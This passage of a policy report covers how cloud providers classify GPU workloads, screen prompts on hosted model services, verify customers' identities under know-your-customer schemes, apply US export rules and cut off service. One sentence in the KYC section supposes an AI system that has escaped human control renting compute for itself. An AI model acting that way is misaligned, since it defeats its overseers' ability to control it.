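Compute accounting measures the size of a job, and workload classification tries to establish what type of job it is. Heim and colleagues want providers to separate AI from other uses of accelerators, such as graphics and scientific simulation, and then to separate the stages of a model's life: early experiments, the main training run, later refinement, and use. They set out a process for frontier-scale customers:

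1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. This may be only a few configurations, and the provider can ignore everything else.
2. It collects signals from jobs on that hardware whose type it already knows, either by running the jobs itself or by simulating them.
3. It uses these examples to set simple thresholds by hand, or to train a classifier, which is a program that learns which patterns go with which type of job.
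4. When a customer asks for such hardware, the provider checks the customer's identity and asks what the hardware is for. It then compares the answer with the classifier's output and investigates further if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

The method depends on training and inference leaving different traces. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a fairly constant level for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Use of the chips that serve a chatbot rises and falls with demand, and those chips constantly exchange data with users.

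The main evidence available in 2024 came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 jobs run on accelerators. Classifiers trained on it distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Recognising a model's design is a somewhat different task from separating training from inference, and Heim and colleagues gave three further reasons why the result might not carry over to a commercial cloud. The jobs were mostly run by researchers, whose software and data were more uniform than those of real customers. The studies covered few types and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

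Newer tests deal with some of this. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They logged nine readings once a second that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the customer's job, whereas the more detailed profiling tool in an earlier proposal makes it at least 13 times slower.

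Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When they trained it on eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99%, which partly answers the worry about hardware. The method should also work for a physical reason. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass used in inference. Training on a piece of text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it. But Rahman and Tajdari still chose and ran the jobs themselves, on machines with at most eight GPUs.

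Other researchers measure power from outside the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other tasks. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the short drop in power when the chip updates the model's parameters. An outside probe is useful mainly when the owner of the machines might fake the software readings, so it would help a regulator inspecting a data centre more than a provider watching its tenants. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another option for untrusted machines, inferring how busy a GPU is from the timing and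 memory behaviour of test computations.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a facility's power supply would be enough to detect AI training. Their method searches five minutes of readings for the rhythm of training, which repeats about once a second and drifts as individual chips slow down or recover. Using only simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Any other load with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

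All these figures are for customers who don't disguise their work. Disguise lowers the figures, sometimes a great deal, but it usually makes training slower or less efficient. Honest customers may also become harder to classify as methods change, as Heim and colleagues expected. For example, in reinforcement learning, now an important part of frontier training, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so a large share of the training run is inference.

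High accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing to be found is rare. As an illustration, suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads, of which 20 are relevant to a regulator. A test that detects 95% of relevant workloads and wrongly flags 5% of the rest gives:

- 20 × 0.95 = 19 true alarms
- 9,980 × 0.05 = 499 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 27 is real. The error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured would produce about 20 true alarms and 305 false ones, so about one alarm in 16 would be real. In their own test, 97% of the alarms were correct, but well over half of their runs were training, while only 0.2% of the workloads here are relevant.

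The provider can greatly reduce false alarms by first using billing records to rule out small workloads. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 workloads use enough chips to matter, and all 20 relevant ones are among them. The original test, with its 5% error rate, would then produce 19 true alarms and four false ones, few enough for staff to investigate each. Filtering by size helps far more than improving the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 98%.

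This makes workload classification plausible for frontier training but nearly useless for detecting misuse by small customers. If a fraudster ran an open-weight model on eight rented accelerators, the provider could correctly classify the workload as inference but learn nothing about the scam messages.

### Where a provider can screen content

When a fraudster runs a model on rented machines, the prompts go to software the fraudster installed. They normally cross the provider's network encrypted, and the provider has promised not to look inside the machines. If the fraudster used a managed model service instead, each prompt would reach the provider's own software as readable text. The provider could check the prompt before the model answers, check the answer, and compare both with the account's earlier requests.

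AWS said in early 2026 that classifiers on Amazon Bedrock assign a type of harm and a confidence level to prompts and answers, and that it uses the results to look for repeated violations. It might also give model developers anonymised statistics. Bedrock also checks images for child sexual abuse material and blocks any it finds, and AWS may report it to the US clearing house for such cases.

The difference in monitoring between Bedrock and SageMaker is partly AWS's choice. SageMaker is an AWS service on which customers deploy models, with more control than they have on Bedrock. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* states that AWS also runs automated checks on SageMaker when customers deploy versions of its Nova models that were made with its Nova Forge service. AWS supplies both the underlying model and the serving system, so it can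 build in the checks and make them part of the terms. It cannot do this when a customer downloads another company's model and runs it on a bare machine. It also cannot screen requests that people send directly to a developer such as Anthropic, even if the developer's model runs on AWS hardware.

### Abuse monitoring on Bedrock, Azure and Google Cloud

The terms for hosted models changed several times in 2026. Early in the year, AWS promised Bedrock customers that Bedrock would not store their prompts and answers and that no human would review them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With earlier models,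 prompts and answers had stayed within AWS.

Under the current terms, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. It no longer sends the data to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers can set their accounts to forbid storage, but Bedrock then blocks their requests to these two models. Anthropic classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", a label that according to AWS (2026) carries extra rules on retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered. A model's developer can thus decide how closely a cloud provider monitors the model's users.

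By contrast, Microsoft and Google monitor by default and exempt some customers. Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, according to *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, an answer by a Microsoft employee (Singh, 2025). A post on Microsoft Tech Community explains that people review a sample of flagged material. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives a limit of 90 days for Google's standard monitoring. The table compares the main terms.

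| Service | What the provider stores for abuse monitoring | Human review | How a customer can avoid storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, except suspected child sexual abuse images | Only of such images | No action needed |
| Bedrock: OpenAI models, except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | None mentioned; automated analysis | Eligible customers can request zero retention |
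| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff may review flagged traffic | Approval case by case, otherwise by not using the model |
| Azure OpenAI | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Microsoft staff may review a sample of flagged material | Eligible customers can apply for modified monitoring |
| Google Cloud: Google's standard models | Prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff may review flagged prompts | By request |
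| Google Cloud: "Advanced AI" models, including Anthropic's | Prompts and responses | Google staff may review flagged prompts | May not be possible |

Even when a customer is exempt from storage, automated checks still run on its requests as they pass through and can lead to action against severe or repeated abuse, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human review. It offers modified monitoring to "managed customers", which in practice means larger organisations with a Microsoft account team. Google's standard monitoring covers only customers on its ordinary Google Cloud terms of service, so a company with a different agreement may fall outside it. For "Advanced AI" models, Google Cloud says that both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to analyse the logs.

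These exemptions make commercial sense, because the law may bar a bank or hospital from letting outsiders read its files, and such organisations are unlikely to be fronts for criminals. But thieves prize their accounts for the high spending limits, and a thief who steals a key from an exempt company also gets its exemption.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the main argument for storing data. Serious misuse can consist of many harmless-looking tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. One request might ask for a list of the software on a server, another for known faults in one of those programs, and a third for a script to test the fault. A system that deletes each request after checking it cannot connect them. Stolen credentials are also hard to spot without a record of how the real owner normally behaves.

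Anthropic announced its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 as a compromise. Stored prompts and answers can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. If they find any, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate. Until the system is ready, eligible customers don't have to let their prompts and answers be stored at all. On Bedrock, this exemption lasts until the end of December 2026.

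The arrangement suits a bank whose key has been stolen or whose employee is misusing an account, because the bank wants to know. It would do little against a customer that is itself the attacker, because the warning would only tell the attacker that its activity had been noticed. The system's usefulness therefore depends largely on who is eligible. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks, and a sham company would have trouble passing for one of those.

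OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed another solution, "Private Safety Processing", which looks for risks across several interactions without OpenAI retaining the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal and was testing the system with early customers. Unlike an alarm that goes only to the customer, this signal would also help when the customer is the culprit. It would be weaker evidence than a stored conversation, because OpenAI could not reread the exchange to check for a false alarm.

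### Proving facts without revealing data

Confidential computing may let providers check things about rented machines that they currently cannot check without looking at customers' code and data. It uses a "trusted execution environment", a protected part of a processor that hides code and data from the provider's staff and from the provider's software on the same machine. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do many server processors from AMD and Intel.

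The chip can also give an outsider evidence of what is running inside. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer's new model passes a test for dangerous knowledge of biology, but the developer doesn't want to hand over the model. They agree on a test program, and the developer loads it and the model into the protected area. The chip computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the contents. After the test, the chip signs the two hashes and the score with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The regulator verifies the signature, checks that the first hash matches the agreed program, and keeps the second to compare with the model that the developer later releases, learning nothing else about the model except its score.

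Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use the same approach to prove how much compute a training run used, or whether they used a particular dataset. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and researchers had done less work on proofs about training than on proofs about finished models. One method for verifying training data still required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier.

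Even a perfect proof covers only what happened inside the protected area. A developer could prove that one training run left out all data on dangerous viruses, then include the data in another run on other machines. To rule that out, a regulator would have to account for all the developer's chips, which means relying on billing records again. A program's fingerprint is also meaningless unless somebody trustworthy has read the program and knows what it does.

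A trusted execution environment gives the same protection to customers who misuse AI. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model in one hides the model and the messages from the provider, but the provider can still see the account name, the number of machines, the hours of use, the power draw and the volume of network traffic. The provider may get less information from inside the server, because Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in confidential mode to stop attackers from using them to infer secrets.

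Heim and colleagues consider this secrecy an advantage, particularly with foreign customers, because no government can force a provider to hand over data the provider cannot read. If such secrecy became widespread, providers would be safer places to keep a valuable model but less able to notice misuse. They could recover some of that ability by requiring customers who rent very large clusters to provide proofs about their work, but they could hardly impose this on someone who needs only eight accelerators and can rent them elsewhere.

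## Checking the identity of cloud customers

A cloud provider can tell from power readings and billing records that somebody is training a large model, but not who. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to establish that. A business using them verifies a customer's identity before selling to it, then keeps looking for signs that the customer lied. Governments have required banks to do this for decades. US law has no general equivalent for cloud providers, although the White House first ordered one in January 2021 and Microsoft asked Congress for one in December 2026.

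The provider has to check a company's papers and also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because almost anyone can register a company under a harmless name. The US Treasury counts anyone who, directly or indirectly, holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. Suppose a firm called Lakeside Analytics asks to rent 10,000 accelerators. A foreign holding company owns all its shares, and one woman owns the holding company. She is Lakeside's beneficial owner, although her name doesn't appear in its share register. If she gave five friends 20% each, none of them would reach 25%, and the provider would have to discover that she still controls Lakeside.

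### A scheme for frontier-scale customers

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government require such checks for customers who use enough compute to train a frontier model. They would set the threshold as a total number of computing operations, starting at roughly the number used to train the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

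OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. For H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 14 million chip-hours

A customer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 58 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would pass after about 29 and 46 days. The provider should finish its checks before the customer reaches the threshold, and cut off any customer who reaches it unchecked. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team, and because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

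The provider would collect proof that the company exists, its address and tax number, and a list of its directors. It would also collect the dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and official identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners, and check them against government registers. The customer would outline what the compute is for, and the provider would watch for use that doesn't fit that explanation. The provider would keep records of the large requests it granted or refused.

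Providers would have to report any customer that matched a government-written "high-risk" profile to the Department of Commerce, which could then order the provider to pause or end the service. The clearest criterion Egan and Heim suggest is a place on an official list, such as the Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. Others are unclear funding, strong links to a "country of concern", and a request for much more compute than today's leading models need. Separately, export rules would require providers to get a licence before supplying compute above the threshold to anyone on the Entity List.

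The looser criteria would flag many innocent customers. Every leading laboratory asks for more compute than the last generation of models needed, because it needs more to train the next one. Links to a country of concern could include a director's current post at a Chinese university, or internet addresses and heavy data traffic there. A report on such grounds is harmless if an official reads it and takes no action, but a cautious provider might turn the customer away.

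Egan and Heim did not expect the scheme to catch everything. It leaves out smaller specialised models, including some that could help design biochemical weapons, and does not cover inference. Providers would also struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose, since workload classification can at best identify the type of task. Requiring a real legal person behind each large account would have the unusual benefit of making it harder for an AI system that had escaped human control to rent compute for itself.

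### What banks' experience suggests

Most of the scheme is taken from the rules US banks follow to stop money laundering. The technology newsletter Interconnected welcomed the same idea in October 2023, partly because large cloud providers already serve banks and know their rules.

| | US banks | The scheme of Egan and Heim |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes through the checks | Everyone who opens an account | Customers approaching the compute threshold |
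| Owners of corporate customers | The bank identifies and verifies them | The same |
| What the firm sees afterwards | The amount, sender and recipient of each payment | Machines and hours, but not code or data |
| Size that triggers action | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | Total operations |
| What it reports | Large cash transactions and suspicious activity, to the Treasury | Customers who match a high-risk profile, to Commerce |
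| International support | Common standards, and 166 national units that share intelligence | None at the start |

The comparison is weakest in the third row. A bank sees the payment it is supposed to judge, even if it can't tell where the money came from, whereas a cloud provider that rents out raw machines doesn't see the model. The provider would therefore rely more than a bank does on the customer's identity, which is what a criminal works hardest to fake.

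Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Most of that money goes on applying the rules to huge numbers of ordinary customers and payments. A scheme that covers a few dozen frontier-scale cloud customers would cost a tiny fraction of that, but the saving would disappear if governments extended the full checks to everyone who rents a GPU.

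Banks also file far more reports than anyone can follow up. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. Their systems raised about 16 million alerts in a year, from which staff filed some 640,000 reports. At the median bank, about 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, because a report can help an investigation without anyone contacting the bank. A bank can face a heavy fine for missing a criminal but usually faces none for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports when in doubt. Cloud providers under a similar law would have the same incentive.

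Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, have been a persistent problem for the Treasury's financial-crime unit. In 2023, Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to disclose their beneficial owners from January 2024 would help. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the rule. A customer can now register a US company without telling the federal government who controls it, and the cloud provider has to rely largely on the customer's own documents to identify the owner.

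From 1972 to 1985, regulators hardly enforced the bank reporting rules, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply, but so did evasion. People broke large cash deposits into amounts below $10,000, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime in itself. Cloud customers could similarly split a training run between accounts or providers. Egan and Heim propose that each provider check whether several accounts belong to one customer, which most already do to prevent things like free-trial abuse. To catch a customer who uses several providers, the providers would have to compare records. Egan and Heim suggest using private set intersection for this, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the names on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

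### US rules on cloud customers and remote access

One set of US rules would require cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, originally to stop hackers from renting American servers. A second set limits China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies use over the internet.

The first track began in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make companies that rent out computing infrastructure verify their foreign account holders. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the effort to AI, and in January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that combined the two orders. Providers would have to run a written programme to identify foreign customers and beneficial owners, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also tell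 Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. He did not revoke the 2021 order behind the identity checks, which he had signed himself, so Commerce kept the authority to finish that half of the rule. In December 2026, Microsoft was still asking for a legal duty to check customers, so Commerce had probably not brought one into force.

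The chip controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best accelerators to China, but the US Commerce Department had long treated renting out computing power as a service, not as an export of the machine. A Chinese company could therefore legally use a chip in Virginia or Malaysia that it couldn't buy. In May 2025 the department narrowed this gap slightly with guidance that, under existing law, a company may need a licence if it knows that its chips or services will help train a model for a Chinese customer's work on military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a provider can't ignore obvious signs of such work, but the guidance did not require providers to check the identity of all their cloud customers.

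Congress has tried to close the gap with legislation. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of a chip much as it controls the chip's export. In June two House members, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act because, as Gottheimer put it, China could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), their bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce. Voluntary reporting is much weaker than a duty to verify every large customer.

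The administration announced new controls on China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, according to *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026). *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) describes a new Commerce regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced compute. Yet three weeks later, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Chinese companies could still use Nvidia hardware through data centres in the US, which Commerce had quietly allowed under both Biden and Trump.

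| Measure | What it does or would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2021 | Tells Commerce to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Not revoked with Executive Order 14110 |
| Commerce proposal of January 2024 | Sets out those checks and adds reports on foreign AI training | Apparently not in force; the AI reports lost their supporting order |
| Executive Order 14110 | Directed Commerce to seek reports on foreign AI training, among much else | Revoked in January 2025 |
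| Commerce guidance of May 2025 | Explains when AI training for Chinese customers may need a licence | Advice on existing law, with no general duty to check identity |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would give Commerce explicit power over remote use of chips | Passed by the House; also needs the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act | Would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
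| Controls of November 2026 | Restrict China's remote access to advanced compute | Issued; Chinese use of chips in US data centres still reported in December |

The two tracks depend on each other. To obey a ban on renting to Chinese companies, a provider must know which of its customers are Chinese, including those with a Singaporean address or an American name. The November controls give providers a strong reason to identify their customers, even without a law that prescribes how.

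### Microsoft's proposal of December 2026

Microsoft has argued for know-your-customer (KYC) checks since 2023. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that the company wanted checks like those banks run on their customers, along with licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the idea to the Senate that September, calling for AI developers to know their customers, their cloud and their content (Smith, 2023).

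Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes a new version that reaches further down the supply chain than Egan and Heim's scheme. It would cover customers who obtain frontier-scale compute and those who get elevated access to a model's high-risk capabilities. The second group could include a security company that wants a hosted model to help it attack test systems, which the model would refuse to do for the public. Checks would take place at several points, because cloud providers know who rents the machines, while model developers or platform operators know who has special access.

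Each provider would have to find out who the customer is and who ultimately controls the access. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* adds that the checks would extend to intermediaries and continue after the customer gets access. At that stage, Microsoft wants providers to look for signs of a compromised account, evasion or serious misuse. It also wants governments to agree on minimum standards for verifying owners and keeping records, and on common triggers for "enhanced due diligence", a closer investigation of riskier customers. Without these shared rules, a customer refused in one country could go to a provider in another.

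Providers would also have to flag potentially suspicious activity by customers, according to *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Microsoft separately proposes that firms that deploy AI report serious AI incidents within 72 hours, according to Zorz (2026) in *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks*. A provider might flag a customer with a false address before anything has happened, whereas an incident report describes harm or a failure that has already occurred.

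Microsoft wants mandatory government tests before the release of models at the "true frontier". Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that it would exempt open-weight models so that smaller developers don't face rules they can't meet. NodoZone's *Microsoft propone controles de identidad para la IA en la nube* (2026) explains that Smith sees checks on cloud customers' identities as a way to deal with open-weight models, which nobody can fully withdraw once they are public.

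This would work better for some users of open-weight models than for others. A group that rents thousands of accelerators to retrain a large open model for cyberattacks would probably count as a frontier-scale customer. A fraudster who rents eight to write scam messages would not, and would need no special access to the model because it runs on the rented server. Microsoft could lower the threshold enough to include the fraudster, but the checks would then cover a large part of the cloud market. Microsoft would also still learn only a name, and a professional fraudster could probably supply a stolen one.

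Microsoft would gain commercially from parts of this. It already has compliance staff and, according to KBY Technologies, runs risk-based checks on Foundry, its platform for hosted models. A new competitor would have to build all that or accept Microsoft's offer to share its tools. Sparing open-weight models also helps Microsoft because it rents out machines to run them, and The News International notes that the growth of these models creates demand for cloud computing beyond the few big developers. NodoZone rightly cautions that a possible benefit doesn't prove a motive. The overlap is still a reason to examine who pays for the checks and who sees the results, since Microsoft develops its own models and would be collecting information about rivals' plans.

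Other large providers have said less about KYC. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited a specific request for KYC from Microsoft, but only broader voluntary safety commitments from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Interconnected named OpenAI, then mainly a customer of Microsoft's cloud, as the other company pushing for KYC. KBY Technologies reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, backs the argument that slowing AI down would help China, though that is an objection to AI regulation in general, not specifically to identity checks.

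Smith wants Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027. The same report says that the Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bill. Customer checks may have better prospects than the rest of the package, because they also serve the administration's China policy. In July 2026, Stan (2026, *Brad Smith*) reported that Smith had complained, after abrupt export-control moves against Anthropic and OpenAI, that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules. With a law on customer checks, providers could at least know in advance whom they have to investigate.

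### Three customers

A provider learns almost nothing from checking the identity of a well-known laboratory. If Anthropic wants to rent 50,000 accelerators from a new provider, lawyers will spend weeks on the contract and nobody will doubt who the customer is. The checks could still help the government, which would learn which companies are buying enough compute for a frontier model and could ask about their safety tests. Checks made when an account opens do nothing about a thief who later steals the laboratory's credentials, because the name on the account is still correct. Only the continuing checks in Microsoft's version address that.

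A start-up that rents through a reseller is much harder to check. Suppose a reseller takes 5,000 H100s for a year and divides them equally among 100 start-ups. Under the assumptions above, the reseller's account uses about 6.3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times a threshold set at the level of GPT-4, but each start-up uses only about 3% of the threshold. The cloud provider can mistake these start-ups for one frontier-scale customer. It could also miss a single developer that rents through several resellers, each of which seems to serve many small firms.

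Banks face a similar problem when they hold accounts for foreign banks, whose customers they never meet. US law requires them to examine the foreign bank itself, including how well it checks its own customers. In the cloud, the reseller could likewise verify its customers, and the provider or an outside auditor could check a sample of the reseller's files. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate subletting where relevant, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have extended checks to foreign resellers. A reseller may resist sharing its customer list because the provider could use it to poach those customers. Using an auditor avoids this problem but costs money, and if a chain included three or four small resellers, each one would need an audit.

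The third customer is a Singaporean company that wants to rent 8,000 accelerators in Malaysia from an American provider. It has real offices and pays on time, and a large Chinese technology company owns all its shares. If the provider checked only the company's own papers, it would find nothing wrong. If it checked who owns the company, it would find the parent, provided that the documents are accurate. But if the parent is publicly traded, perhaps no individual holds 25% of it, and a form that covers only individual owners could be nearly blank. The provider also has to ask where the parent has its headquarters, which is a criterion in Egan and Heim's high-risk profile.

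Even after identifying the customer, the provider would have to work out how the November controls apply to this customer and this use. The answer might differ if the same subsidiary asked for machines in Texas, given what Rogelberg found about Chinese companies in American data centres. Of the three cases, KYC adds the most in this one, because ownership changes what the law allows, and neither billing records nor power readings would reveal who owns the customer.

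### Privacy, cost and competition

Identity checks create files of passport details, home addresses and business plans that hackers would like to steal and governments could misuse. Egan and Heim reply that companies already give most of this information to their banks, and that the provider needs no access to code or data. This is a good answer for a few dozen companies that each spend tens of millions of dollars, but a weaker one for a researcher who rents one server. It is weaker still for Microsoft's proposal, because looking for misuse on a hosted model can mean reading what people write to it.

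The burden on small providers depends on how much of the compliance work is the same regardless of a provider's size. Suppose a compliance team costs $2 million a year. Volta, a new provider with a six-year, $10 billion contract from Anthropic, would spend about 0.1% of that contract's annual revenue on the team. A provider with annual sales of $10 million would spend 20% of its revenue. Egan and Heim avoid most of the problem by covering only providers that can supply frontier-scale compute, and Microsoft offers to share tools. But a small firm that relies on Microsoft's software to approve its customers has one more reason to worry about Microsoft as a competitor. Interconnected supported know-your-customer checks for clouds but expected them to strengthen the biggest providers, and admitted it had no good solution.

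The same newsletter questions whether a compute threshold is the right trigger. It proposes that providers continually check all their customers against official blacklists, because the government would want to know if a terrorist group ran even a tiny job on an American provider's chips. Thresholds also become outdated as developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Egan and Heim therefore say the government should review the threshold regularly. They also suggest a second tier of light checks for every infrastructure customer, with full investigations only near the frontier. Comparing names with a list is cheap, and software can do most of it. But these checks would mostly stop careless adversaries, since a serious one would use a front company to avoid detection.

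Finally, foreign customers may leave. A German company that dislikes sending its directors' details to an American provider, which may have to pass them to the US government, can look for a European one. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, it could push customers towards countries with looser rules. They wanted other governments to adopt the same checks, with a body like the one that sets standards against money laundering, and saw the threat of withholding American chips as a last resort. Microsoft also called for a common international baseline. Egan and Heim preferred checks and narrow limits on Chinese customers to a blanket ban on their cloud access, because a provider can switch off a rented chip at any time, while nobody can recall one that has been sold. A ban might also send those customers to Chinese providers, where American officials could not see what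 they were doing.

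## Refusing or withdrawing service

A cloud provider can cut a customer off within minutes, because its software controls which accounts can use which machines. Providers routinely do this to customers who don't pay. Deciding whether to cut off a customer over AI misuse is harder, because the provider may have little evidence of what happened, and the customer may have millions of users who did nothing wrong.

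### From a query to a closed account

Heim and colleagues describe other options besides closing the account. A provider could first ask the customer for an explanation, as a bank does about an odd payment, or slow down the suspicious work while it investigates. The table lists the main measures and how each would harm a customer who turns out to be innocent.

| Measure | What the provider does | Cost to an innocent customer |
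|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the customer to explain, for example, a training run it did not mention | Staff time, and perhaps some business secrets |
| Throttling | Reduces the customer's computing power during an investigation | Delay |
| Suspending one task | Shuts down the machines doing the suspicious work | Loss of that work since the last saved copy |
| Closing the account | Ends access to all machines and services | Everything stops, including services for the customer's own users |
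| Reporting | Sends the details to the police or a regulator | An investigation, possibly without the customer's knowledge |

A provider can report a customer as well as taking any of the other measures, or instead of them. Police who are watching a criminal may prefer that the provider leave the customer's service unchanged. Heim and colleagues also mention fines and refusing service in advance. For example, a provider could withhold compute for a very large training run until the developer proves it has notified the government.

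Throttling disrupts a training run more than a chatbot, which would just answer more slowly. The chips in a training run work in step, so if the provider takes away half of them, the run stops. Engineers then have to restart it from the last saved copy on the remaining chips, at about half the speed.

When a provider enforces its own terms of service, it decides what counts as a breach and how much evidence is enough. A customer who disagrees can argue that the provider broke the contract. When a government orders the cut-off, officials make those decisions and the provider carries them out, so the customer has to argue that the law doesn't allow the order. The difference can be hard to see from outside, because officials may ask a company to act "voluntarily" before they order it to.

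In 2024, Heim and colleagues rated closing an account as highly feasible, but considered it impossible to stop a particular model on rented machines without looking at the customer's code or data. To close an account, the provider cancels its credentials, shuts down its machines and blocks its traffic, without needing to know what the machines were doing. A model is a file of numbers among the customer's other files. The provider could compare the file's hash with the hashes of banned models, but it would have to read the customer's disk, and the customer could get a new hash by slightly changing one parameter. Stopping the whole server would also stop everything else on it, and the customer could start the same model elsewhere.

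This problem does not arise on a managed model service, because the provider loaded the model itself and can withdraw it while leaving the others running.

### Amazon and Parler, January 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, had run on AWS since 2018 and removed as few posts as possible. On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. On 9 January, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January, according to the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington. Parler went offline that night.

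AWS made this decision itself, under its own acceptable-use policy. It told the court, with examples, that it had repeatedly raised violent posts with Parler over the previous weeks. Parler replied that AWS had seemed happy to work with it on moderation and even to expand their business. But Parler did not deny that the posts broke the policy, and it admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. The evidence was unusually easy to check because the posts were on a public website, so AWS did not have to look inside Parler's servers.

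Parler sued AWS on 11 January, had a video hearing on the 14th, and on the 21st lost its request for an order restoring the service. Its contract said that either side could end the agreement if the other left a serious breach uncorrected for 30 days, and Parler argued that AWS owed it those 30 days. But the next clause let AWS suspend or terminate the service immediately upon notice if Parler was in breach, so the 30-day period gave Parler little protection.

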